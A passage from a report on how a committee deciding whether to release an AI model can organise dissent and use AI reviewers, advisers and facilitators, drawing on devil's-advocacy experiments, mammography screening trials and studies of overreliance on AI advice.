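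Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found in an experiment that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than free discussion when members held different facts. They caution that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger, and an advocate can't cite facts that only her colleagues have.

Assigned and real dissent may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two options over several decisions. Groups were less inclined to keep funding a losing option when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them played devil's advocate. A company that has spent a year on a model faces a similar temptation to keep investing in it when it is doing badly.

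Before deciding whether to appoint an opponent, the chair needs to know if members already disagree, but announcing preferences at the start of a meeting makes groups worse at solving hidden profiles. Private written ballots would avoid this problem. If the ballots are split, the chair can make sure the group fully discusses the minority's reasons. If they are unanimous, the chair can appoint an opponent and give her time to prepare.

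Preparation may make up for some of what an appointed opponent lacks. In her interview with Schlitz, Nemeth praises a practice at Finchwood Capital, an investment firm. After the firm decides to buy a stock, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and has to defend it under questioning. Nemeth calls this about as close as a group can get to real dissent without a dissenter. This is one firm's practice, not an experiment, but a committee could adopt it easily, and several days with the evidence file would also give the writer a second chance to find faults in the evidence.

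### False alarms and votes

None of the measures described so far included false alarms, and a reviewer appointed to find faults will probably raise more of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the security engineer catches 60% of real faults after being appointed, instead of 40%, but wrongly flags 30% of sound passages instead of 10%. If the other two reviewers perform as before and one reviewer's report is enough to list an item, the committee catches 86% of the faults instead of 78%, but wrongly flags 43% of sound passages instead of 27%. On the example file, the merged list grows from about eight real faults and five false alarms to about nine of each. At ten minutes per item, catching the extra fault takes the committee a little over half an hour more.

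In the release vote, however, an opponent who must argue against every release gives the same verdict on sound and unsound models, so her vote carries no information. If a committee of three counts it anyway under majority rule, either of the other two members can block the model alone. With the error rates from the running example, the committee would then block 19% of sound models instead of 3%, and 64% of unsound ones instead of 35%. Some committees might want to be that cautious, but they could get the same result openly by changing the quorum. The others should weigh the opponent's arguments and leave her out of the count, or let her cast a sincere vote at the end.

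### What opposition costs the people involved

Roberto distinguishes disagreement about the task, which tends to improve decisions, from friction between people, which makes them less committed to the result and less willing to work together. But the two usually rise together. Waddell and colleagues found that their devil's advocacy groups made better decisions but had more personal conflict, and they recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism. Real dissent has similar drawbacks. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that it can prolong discussions and weaken a group's cohesion, until members withdraw from the task or the group.

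The dissenter may suffer the most. Insurance Thought Leadership's *A Method for Avoiding Group Think* quotes an executive who warned that devil's advocates who are occasionally right "will get hunted down and killed by the antibodies in a company", because whenever they win an argument, someone else loses. That is one person's impression, but the problem is real for a safety committee, whose most useful objection may delay a product that hundreds of colleagues have worked on.

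Assigning someone the role of opponent gives her some protection, since everyone knows she is doing what the chair asked, but it also gives colleagues a reason to take her less seriously. Rotating the role would at least keep one person from becoming known as the obstacle. Sincere objectors need different protection. In a larger committee, the chair could provide some of it by circulating written objections without names, as in the Delphi method.

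## Whether AI should be a separate reviewer or everyone's adviser

A committee that uses an AI must decide when its members see the AI's findings. It can keep the AI as a separate reviewer and merge its list with the human lists at the end, or make it an adviser whose list every member sees before judging. If the AI is an adviser, a single mistake in its list can affect every member's judgment.

Suppose the AI in the running example catches 60% of the faults, and its misses are independent of the human reviewers' misses. When it advises, each reviewer reports 90% of the real faults it points out. The number of faults the committee catches then depends on how well the reviewers search for those the AI didn't mention.

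| Arrangement | Faults one person reports | Faults on the merged list |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 78% |
| AI reviews separately | 40% | 91% |
| AI advises, people search as well as before | 70% | 91% |
| AI advises, people search half as well where it is silent | 62% | 79% |
| AI advises, people learn from it and search better | 74% | 95% |

If people check less carefully wherever the AI flags nothing, each still improves from catching 40% of faults to 62%, so a test of individuals would make the AI look like a success. But the committee catches barely more than it did without AI, and 12 percentage points less than if it had merged the AI's list with the others. In the last row, reviewers learn what to look for from the AI's findings, so each catches 50% of the faults the AI missed instead of 40%. These figures are invented, but they show that the damage comes from assuming a page is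 fine because the AI flagged nothing on it.

A separate AI reviewer also adds false alarms. If it wrongly flags 10% of sound passages, the merged list for the example file contains one or two more false alarms. When the AI is an adviser, members can reject its false alarms before they reach the list.

### Mammograms with two readers

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on separate AI reviewers, because radiologists answer the same yes-or-no question about a great many women and it usually becomes clear later who was right. In Germany and many other countries, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If both radiologists miss a cancer, doctors may diagnose it before the next screening, in which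 case it is called an interval cancer.

A second reader catches cancers that a single reader would miss. In the Norwegian data behind *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, 23% of the cancers found at screening had been spotted by only one of the two radiologists. Double reading still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% of them between 2011 and 2016.

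The ScreenTrustCAD study added AI to double reading as an independent reader. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist and the AI together found about 4% more cancers (confidence interval from no difference to 9% more), and the AI alone found about 2% fewer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reviews the trials, reports that both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

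ScreenTrustCAD also tested the AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists, who did not see its results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the mammogram went to the consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Using three readers worked better than using two. This is close to having members search for problems separately and then judge the findings together, since any one reader could get a case discussed but could not alone have the woman recalled.

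### What arbitrators do with the AI's findings

Two studies of British screening, published in March 2026, suggest that an AI can find cancers that people miss, and that people then overrule some of those findings. The first looked back at 115,973 scans from women whose later health was known. Imperial College London, whose researchers took part, reports that Google's AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. The AI also flagged 25% of the interval cancers, all of which the original screening had missed, so its errors must have differed somewhat from the radiologists'.

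The companion study covered 50,000 women and replaced the second reader with the AI. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* notes that a radiologist paired with the AI needed a third reader to settle disagreements more often than two radiologists did. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases, following their normal procedure. After arbitration, the radiologist and AI were no worse than two human readers on either misses or false alarms.

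The arbitrators corrected some of the AI's false alarms, but according to the abstract on cancer.fr, they also overruled it on some women who later developed interval cancers. This resembles the inspection meetings that dropped faults only one reviewer had noticed. An arbitrator who looks at the same image and sees nothing has little reason to trust the AI over a colleague, especially if the AI can't explain its finding. A committee will probably be just as doubtful of a finding that only its AI reviewer makes. It should not delete such a finding just because nobody else noticed it.

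### When the AI sorts the scans and marks them

In the largest randomised trial, Sweden's MASAI, the AI instead scored each mammogram for risk and sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. It also advised the radiologists by marking suspicious areas. About 90% of the mammograms had a single human reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the reading workload fell by 44%.

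*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for about 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with ordinary double reading. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more. It narrowly did so, with a confidence interval that extended to an 18% increase. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers and double reading caught 73.8%, both with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%.

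AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women (6.4 instead of 5.0), but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may still have helped, particularly as the catch rate rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began. But a similar count could mislead a committee, because an AI adviser that finds many real but minor faults will raise the percentage caught even if the serious ones still get through.

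MASAI is strong evidence that one person with an AI adviser can do as well as two people without one. It is much weaker evidence about a panel whose members all consult the same AI, because few of its mammograms had more than one human reader. In a Korean study, AI support raised detection by 13.8%, but the study has the same limitation because only one radiologist reads each mammogram in that programme.

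These trials don't show whether a separate AI reader is better than an AI that sorts cases. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and the Korean study into one figure, then advises against using it because the three had different research questions. The Norwegian researchers compared the two roles by calculating how each would have performed on old screening results. In one scenario, the AI replaced one of two readers. In another, it dismissed the mammograms it scored in the lower half of its scale and left the rest to two radiologists. Both saved about the same amount of reading. Sorting had a slightly higher estimated detection rate, but the difference was not statistically significant, and no person would have looked at the mammograms the AI dismissed.

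### A verdict with reasons

In these trials, the AI gave scores and marks on images. A language model can also give an argument, which might help people catch its mistakes or make the mistakes more convincing. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting wrong advice from an AI.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, had 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screen 48 proposals submitted to a global health competition. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a pass-or-fail verdict from GPT-4 without reasons, or the same kind of verdict with written reasons.

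Evaluators with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. Whether the AI gave reasons made no difference when it recommended passing a proposal or rejecting it on an objective criterion. When the AI recommended rejection on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed it 12 points more often if it gave reasons. Experts were no more resistant to the AI's recommendations than other evaluators.

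Most of the AI's influence seems to have come from the verdict itself. Evaluators who could see the verdict agreed with it about 75% of the time, whether or not it came with reasons, compared with 54% for those who couldn't see it, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Agreement is not necessarily overreliance, since the AI may be right, so the researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of a panel of four experts.

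*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the conference version of the study, found that evaluators did better with AI verdicts than without them, and that adding reasons to the verdicts did not improve their decisions further. The 2026 revision, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, concludes that bare verdicts improved decisions but verdicts with reasons did not. With reasons, evaluators were less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, and they rejected more proposals that the panel thought should go forward.

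The researchers call those rejections false negatives, but in a release vote they would be false alarms. In this experiment, the AI's reasons made people more cautious. A release committee has more to fear from an AI that argues persuasively for approval. The reasons did not increase agreement with the AI's approvals here, but this is only mildly reassuring, because evaluators lose little by rejecting a stranger's proposal, while committee members may be under pressure from colleagues to approve.

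### Reasons that people can check

The AI's reasons helped a great deal in another experiment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right. Those who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right, better than the AI's own 60%. The group that saw explanations overruled wrong answers more often than people in the other conditions, but still less than half the time.

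The same researchers had first emphasized the opposite result from another task, in which people corrected the AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time when it explained itself and 37.5% of the time when it gave only the probability that it was right. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes how they changed their conclusion. The first version of the researchers' paper warned of a "Persuasion Paradox". The August 2026 revision reports that the differences in correcting mistakes were not quite statistically significant, and concludes that no kind of support works best everywhere.

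Whether a reason helps probably depends on how hard it is to check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as much work as doing the task, and people simply accepted the AI's answer. People are more likely to think about an explanation that is simpler than the task. "The percentages on page 40 don't match the counts" is that kind of explanation, because finding the mismatch takes far longer than checking it. To check "The safeguards are proportionate to the risk", a reader would have to redo the whole assessment.

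People can be swayed even on questions that no evidence settles. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, repeated Asch's experiment with moral dilemmas, using a scripted voice that participants believed was an AI and that gave answers most people would reject. When the voice added a sentence or two of philosophical justification, participants conformed considerably more, about as much as they did to a unanimous group of people. The release decision also involves judgments that nobody can prove, so a committee should be more wary of an AI's reasons when making that decision than when looking for faults.

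An AI adviser can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people faced hard questions that they could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. When AI advice was available, people almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the effect but did not remove it.

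These experiments used an AI that was wrong by design, so they can't show whether AI advice does harm overall. They do suggest that an AI adviser could keep a committee from hearing useful answers. A biologist who says "I can't tell from this file whether the test was hard enough" has found a gap in the evidence. If the AI has already given her a fluent answer, she may never report the gap.

### When advice makes errors more varied

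*Tool and tutor* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found in a Chinese teaching hospital that a shared AI adviser made people less likely to make the same mistakes, contrary to the main objection to such advisers. In the study, 336 medical trainees looked at 30 lung scans, half of them showing cancer, and said which did. Some saw an AI's estimate of the probability of cancer while they worked, along with measurements and an outline of the suspicious spot. Others had the AI only in a training session beforehand, both in training and while judging the scans, or not at all. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

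The researchers then combined the trainees' separate answers into imaginary committees of three that decided by majority vote.

| When trainees had AI | One trainee right | Majority of three right | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| While diagnosing only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

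Voting added about seven points with AI during diagnosis, compared with less than three without it, and the result with AI came closer to what independent voters would have achieved.

For each mistake a trainee made, He and colleagues also counted how many others in the same condition had made it. The average fell from 47 without AI to 26 with AI during diagnosis. Part of that fall is automatic, because trainees with AI made fewer mistakes and so had fewer to share. But the mistakes also became less concentrated on the same scans. If each group's mistakes had been spread evenly over the scans, the averages would have been about 27 without AI and 20 with it. The actual average was therefore about 20 above an even spread without AI, but only about 6 above it with AI.

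The likely explanation is that the unaided trainees were already making the same mistakes. They had attended the same lecture and misread the same difficult scans. The AI was right about most scans, so following it removed many of these shared mistakes. Many of the remaining errors came from individual trainees ignoring good advice on different scans.

The AI's mistakes did not spread far because trainees disagreed with it on 67% of the scans it got wrong, compared with 23% of those it got right. If each of three people has a one-in-three chance of following a wrong verdict, independently of the others, a majority will follow it 26% of the time. If each has a three-in-four chance, a majority will follow it 84% of the time. Majority voting therefore makes a committee less likely than a single member to adopt an adviser's mistake when each member's chance of accepting it is below half, and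 more likely when that chance is above half.

A shared adviser should therefore make people's errors more varied when their unaided mistakes are similar, when the AI is more accurate than they are, and when they can see enough of the evidence to reject its mistakes. The trainees could see the full scan, but committee members who read only the AI's summary of a file are much less likely to notice its errors.

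The AI's mistakes must also differ from the people's. In the running example, the AI and the security engineer might read the same table of cyberattack results and both miss that the log recorded crashes as failures. The engineer may then take the AI's agreement as confirmation, though it adds no new evidence. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports that MIT researchers found people similarly mistook repeated evidence for an independent second opinion.

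The hospital result is less favourable to an adviser if misses matter most. Trainees with AI only during diagnosis caught fewer cancers than those without it, about 71% compared with 79%. Their accuracy improved because they wrongly flagged far fewer healthy scans, roughly 20% instead of 43% by the reported averages. Accepting more misses for fewer false alarms could be a bad trade for a committee worried about releasing a dangerous model. Only the trainees who had AI in both phases reduced their false alarms without catching fewer cancers.

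The AI also did better alone than most of the people it advised. It was right on 83% of the scans, about the same as a majority vote of three trainees who had its help only while diagnosing. The trainees were beginners, so they had more to gain from its advice than an experienced security engineer would have.

### Judging before seeing the AI

A committee can get some of the benefits of both arrangements by asking members to record their own findings before they see the AI's. Screening programmes already differ in whether radiologists read independently. In Britain, the second radiologist may or may not know what the first decided, but in ScreenTrustCAD the radiologists always read without seeing the AI's results.

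Writing an answer down first protects people from bad advice, as Deutsch and Gerard's line experiment showed. But the advice in the trials that counted was always wrong, so resisting it never made answers less accurate. Real advice is often right, and people who have committed to an answer may resist that too. The forecasters in the study by Bolger and colleagues seldom changed their minds, and they had all answered before they saw anyone else's reasons. No group saw the reasons first, so the study can't show how much of the stubbornness came from committing early.

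The lung scans show how much such resistance could reduce accuracy. The AI was right on 25 scans and wrong on 5. Suppose that judging first had made each trainee reject ten percentage points more of its verdicts, whether right or wrong. On average, each trainee would have corrected 0.5 more mistakes but rejected 2.5 more correct diagnoses. Their accuracy would have fallen from 75.5% to about 69%, almost back to where it was without AI. For accuracy to stay the same, judging first would have to raise the rejection rate for wrong verdicts by five times as much as the rate for right ones.

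A committee looking for faults can avoid this problem by merging the AI's list with the lists its members have already submitted. A reviewer who disagrees with the AI can't remove its findings from the merged list, so good advice stays there until someone checks it. Reviewers can then read the AI's list, search again, and add any faults it brings to mind. Submitting their own lists first also keeps reviewers from skipping pages where the AI flagged nothing, because they don't yet know which pages those are.

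That option isn't available for the release vote, because each member has to say yes or no. The committee could instead take one private ballot before members see the AI's assessment and another afterwards. If two of three members were against release and all three are in favour after reading the AI's argument, the chair knows the argument changed two minds and can ask those members which fact persuaded them. If they can't name one, the first ballot may deserve more weight.

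Members could also learn from an AI on old cases and then review new ones without it. In their second experiment, He and colleagues gave some trainees the AI for the first 15 scans and took it away for the rest. On the later scans, those trainees were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had it. Hypothetical majority votes of three trainees were right 93.2% of the time in the first group and 82.1% in the second. The trainees who had used the AI also shared fewer mistakes. A committee could practise this way on earlier evidence files whose faults are known, and still use the AI as a separate reviewer of the current file.

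The timing seems to matter, though nobody has fully explained why. Trainees who saw the AI's results only in the training session, before they tried any scans themselves, also improved. But voting added little to their accuracy, and they fell further short of what independent voters would have achieved than trainees without AI did. He and colleagues suggest that the session taught everyone to approach cases the same way, while trainees who used the AI during diagnosis compared its results with their own judgments. If that is right, practice should involve judging each old file, not just watching the AI work through it.

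### Several AI reviewers

A committee can add AI reviewers at little cost, but it would gain very little by asking the same model for the same verdict five times. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had language models decide which of two answers was better, on a test with pairs designed to mislead them. They sampled each model repeatedly, with enough randomness for its verdicts to vary, and took a majority vote.

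For the Qwen3 models, the correlation between the errors of repeated votes was between 0.94 and 0.97. Five such votes are worth about 1.05 independent ones by the effective-number formula. For the MiniMax models, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.71, so five votes are worth about 1.3 to 1.4 independent ones.

Across all the repeated-vote panels, predictions of accuracy that assumed independent votes were typically off by about 8 percentage points, while those that allowed for the measured correlation were off by less than one. This is better evidence than the result for the smallest Qwen3 model, whose accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2% when it went from one vote to five. That result is a poor test of voting because, when independent voters are each right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate.

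Mixing models from different families helps, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than independent voters would have, at least when every model got the same prompt. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 across seven families, which makes five models worth about two independent ones. That is clearly better than one model sampled five times, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were different. *Large Language Models as Evaluators for Recommendation Explanations* (2024) recommends combining different models for more accurate and stable ratings.

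These figures come from models choosing between fixed answers. Runs have more room to differ when they search a long file, since one may focus on the cyberattack log and another on the biology tables. Repeated runs might therefore be more useful for finding faults than for voting. A committee can test this by seeding a file with errors and counting how many new real faults each further run finds. In a vote, however, five approvals from the same model should count as roughly one.

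## Whether an AI can supply dissent or run the discussion

An AI can also join the meeting, either to argue against the members or to organise their discussion. In both roles it has advantages over a person. It can object to every release without the career risk a person may face. A human chair may not notice that the biologist has said nothing for ten minutes, but an AI can track who has spoken and ask her what she has read that nobody else has.

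An AI devil's advocate objects because someone instructed it to, and in Nemeth's experiments assigned objections helped less than sincere ones. People who know about the instruction may ignore the AI. They may also defer to it too much, particularly if it runs the discussion and chooses what to summarise.

### Groups with an AI adviser

Groups would have less need of an AI opponent if they reliably caught an AI adviser's mistakes, but the evidence on whether they do is conflicting. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) cite their earlier finding that groups overrely on AI more than individuals do. They suggest that some members treat the AI's answer as a starting point, while others follow the crowd or want to avoid an argument.

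In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found the opposite using 19 logic puzzles. Twenty-two students worked alone with an AI, and another 24 worked with it in six teams of four. The AI was a mock-up that displayed prepared answers, 13 right and 6 wrong. The first nine were correct so that people would come to trust it. The teams relied on it less than the individuals did, and talking to teammates seemed to help people more than the AI did, but six teams are too few to settle the matter.

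The type of task may explain the difference. A student who sees why the AI's answer to a puzzle is wrong can prove it to her teammates. Chiang and colleagues study predictions of whether criminal defendants will reoffend, and nobody can prove such a prediction right or wrong during the discussion.

Majority voting could also push groups toward either accepting or rejecting bad advice, because it amplifies whichever way most members lean. Two experiments could therefore reach opposite results just because one used more tempting advice.

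### Attacking the advice or the majority

Chiang and colleagues tested whether an AI devil's advocate helps groups make better use of another AI's advice. Their 350 participants formed 120 groups of three, though some groups later lost a member. Each group considered eight defendants from a public set of criminal records. For each one, members privately predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat and predicted again. The group's answer was the majority's final prediction.

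The researchers trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with relatively few earlier crimes. In the group tasks, it was correct for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others. Members had no warning of this weakness because they had practised only on the kinds of defendants in its training data, for whom it was correct 75% of the time.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 argued either against RiskComp's prediction or against the view most members started with. One version posted only three short criticisms, at the start of the discussion. The interactive version replied whenever someone's reasoning supported the position it was attacking.

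Only the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp's advice made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about seven percentage points for a right-or-wrong answer, or roughly one extra correct prediction for every two groups. It was barely significant (p = 0.047), and since the researchers compared four kinds of advocate with no advocate, one result like that could easily be chance.

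None of the advocates significantly changed how often groups followed wrong advice, so the experiment provides no firm evidence that an AI opponent reduces overreliance. When the advocate only posted opening criticisms of RiskComp, groups followed RiskComp's correct predictions slightly more often (p = 0.062), which hints that an AI opponent reduces underreliance, the rejection of good advice. Perhaps the groups considered the criticisms, found them weak and so trusted the advice more.

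The interactive advocate helped groups mostly with the kinds of defendants in RiskComp's training data. It didn't reliably help with the defendants RiskComp usually got wrong, where groups most needed it. The advocate was given RiskComp's predictions but no information about its training, so it couldn't identify when the advice was least trustworthy. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving the advocate that information. A committee could give its AI advocate a record of the AI adviser's past mistakes and a description of the cases developers used to test the adviser.

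When GPT-3.5 argued against the majority's view, it had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. The researchers think it may not have argued well enough to change people's minds, or may have made members less confident and less willing to talk. It sometimes repeated the same point until people ignored it. Current models are far more capable, so this result may not hold for them. But people may also find it easier to give up an AI's opinion than their own, which a better model wouldn't change.

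Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful than members of groups without an advocate rated theirs. A committee that chose its format by its members' preferences would probably have rejected the only version that helped.

### Speaking for a junior member

An AI might also help people who have an objection but are afraid to raise it. To create that fear, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that the seniors would decide whether to give them a bonus. The groups chose whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The researchers' instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a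 bold one.

Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In some groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority's view after every eight messages. In others, it did the same, but the junior member could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The senior members didn't know about this feature, so they couldn't tell whether an objection came from the AI or from the junior member.

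The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied with the discussion and the decision, but didn't make them feel any safer. Some said the atmosphere became more open, and one was glad not to be the only person disagreeing.

Having the AI pass on their messages made the juniors feel less safe and more excluded. Their average rating of how safe they felt fell from 4.25 out of 7 without AI to 3.17. In interviews, some seniors said they had paid little attention to the AI's comments because they didn't come from a person. A junior could therefore watch three seniors ignore her argument and be unable to defend it without revealing that it was hers. Anonymous notes in a Delphi process avoid part of this problem because readers know that a colleague wrote them.

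Lee and colleagues measured what people experienced and how much they wrote, but not how good their decisions were. Neither task had a right answer, and the groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time. The experiment therefore can't show whether a committee would catch more errors with either kind of AI.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper, reported the same rise in satisfaction among 12 groups, again with no significant change in safety. The later experiment seems to include these groups, so the earlier result probably isn't independent confirmation. With the AI's counterarguments, juniors' safety ratings have the same average (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15) in both papers.

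### Asking everyone for their facts

An AI facilitator can at least ask members for the private facts that groups facing a hidden profile tend to leave out. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 2026) tested this in an experiment whose main analysis plan they had preregistered. They had 281 groups of five choose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event, and divided 30 facts about the cities so that the second-best city looked best to every member.

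Groups discussed the choice in a chat for ten minutes. Some had no facilitator, and some saw a message at the start asking everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a person or GPT-4o, instructed to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't compare AI with professional facilitators.

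| Facilitation | Everyone added a new fact | Would have chosen the best city by counting the points mentioned | Actually chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Opening message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI | 61% | 63% | 23% |

The AI got people to share more information. It often called on quiet members by name, and its groups mentioned about three more facts than groups without a facilitator. But they didn't make better decisions. Their success rate was eight percentage points lower, though the difference could be due to chance. A rough confidence interval runs from 23 points worse to 6 points better, so a large improvement is unlikely.

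The extra facts could have helped only a little. If groups had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% of those with the AI would have chosen the best city, compared with 60% of those with no facilitator. The bigger problem was that groups didn't use the facts they had. Their choices depended more on what members said about the city they had liked at first than on what they said about the best one. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that a facilitator could pause the discussion from time to time so the group can evaluate what it has heard, or have members rank the options in stages.

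The same thing could happen with the safety filter in the running example. An AI facilitator might get all three reviewers to mention their facts about it, but someone would still have to put those facts together.

### When the AI has every fact

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) had 81 teams of students choose the best of four pilots, a hidden-profile task adapted from the 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. Some teams had three people. Others had three people and a GPT-3.5 chatbot that was given all the information about the four pilots. The rest had two people and a chatbot that was given only the information the third person would have had.

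| Team | Private facts mentioned in discussion | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 39% | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Three people and an AI with all the facts | 79% | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Two people and an AI with one member's facts | 58% | 8 of 28 (29%) |

Teams mentioned more private facts with either chatbot, but only the fully informed one improved their decisions. The researchers had also designed that chatbot to recommend the best pilot, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of hearing more facts from the benefit of hearing the answer. Teams accepted the recommendation about 79% of the time and would have done better by always following it.

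The other chatbot recommended a wrong pilot because the facts it had favored that pilot. Teams rightly rejected that recommendation more often than not, but they didn't make good use of the chatbot's facts. All eight teams that succeeded had a member who had preferred the best pilot before the discussion. Nobody had told the teams how much information the chatbot had. If they had known that it had one member's share of the facts, they might have added those facts to their own and ignored its recommendation.

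A committee should therefore tell its members which documents the AI has read. It could also get closer to the successful arrangement by having each reviewer write down what only they know and giving all the notes to the AI. That would be harder than in the experiment, where Zercher and colleagues gave the chatbot a complete list of facts and told it to compare the pilots' good and bad attributes, counting each equally. Reviewers may leave out facts that seem harmless, and there is no such rule for weighing the facts when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

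### Discussions that people prefer

People tend to like AI facilitation even when it achieves little. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 879 people, in which groups of three spent five minutes discussing how to divide money among three charities. The discussions affected real donations, and groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence on the donations. The first study compared AI facilitators from three companies. The second compared two styles of AI facilitation with no facilitation.

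Facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement in either study, but participants preferred it. Their most common reason was that it was more inclusive, although contributions were no more evenly spread than without it. The facilitators also moved the amounts given to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the AI was influencing the result.

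There was no correct way to divide the money, and the main measure was agreement, so these studies can't show whether sharing more information improves decisions. They do give a committee reason to watch how an AI facilitator affects the outcome. A facilitator that moved members' estimates of a risk by five points could change a close decision, and a committee that measured only agreement wouldn't notice. Collecting members' private estimates before and after the discussion would help reveal such a shift, especially if the committee held some meetings without the AI for comparison.

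A committee can also use the AI before it meets. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 391 groups of three. Some people spent seven minutes talking to an AI about a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. The AI asked what they thought, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing or watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy without AI.

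Discussions after the AI conversations scored higher on a scale measuring how far participants justified their views, respected other people and looked for agreement. About 62% of these groups scored above the median group in the video condition, compared with the 50% expected if the conversations had no effect. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The same AI model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards the style of argument it had encouraged, but Li and colleagues checked its scoring against another model and against human judgments of 108 messages.

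AI-guided reflection improved the discussion only in groups that started with members on both sides of the issue, so a committee whose members all favour release shouldn't count on it to produce dissent. Li and colleagues didn't measure how many facts people shared, and the policies discussed had no right answers, so a better score doesn't show that a group made a better decision.

Opinions within groups also converged during the discussion, most of all after the AI conversations. This has both benefits and drawbacks for a committee looking for errors, because agreement can increase much more than accuracy, as it did in Dalkey's Delphi groups.

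### When AI members become the majority

A company could add several AI members to a committee at little cost, which might change what the group agrees on. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI players in a description game. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired players described the same abstract shape in writing, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were.

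| Share of AI players | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 4% higher |

Players agreed about equally well whether AI made up an eighth or three-quarters of the group. But groups with few AI players settled on human descriptions, with words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with many settled on "triangle" and "square". When AI players made up at least a third of the group, people moved toward the AI's language more than the AI moved toward theirs.

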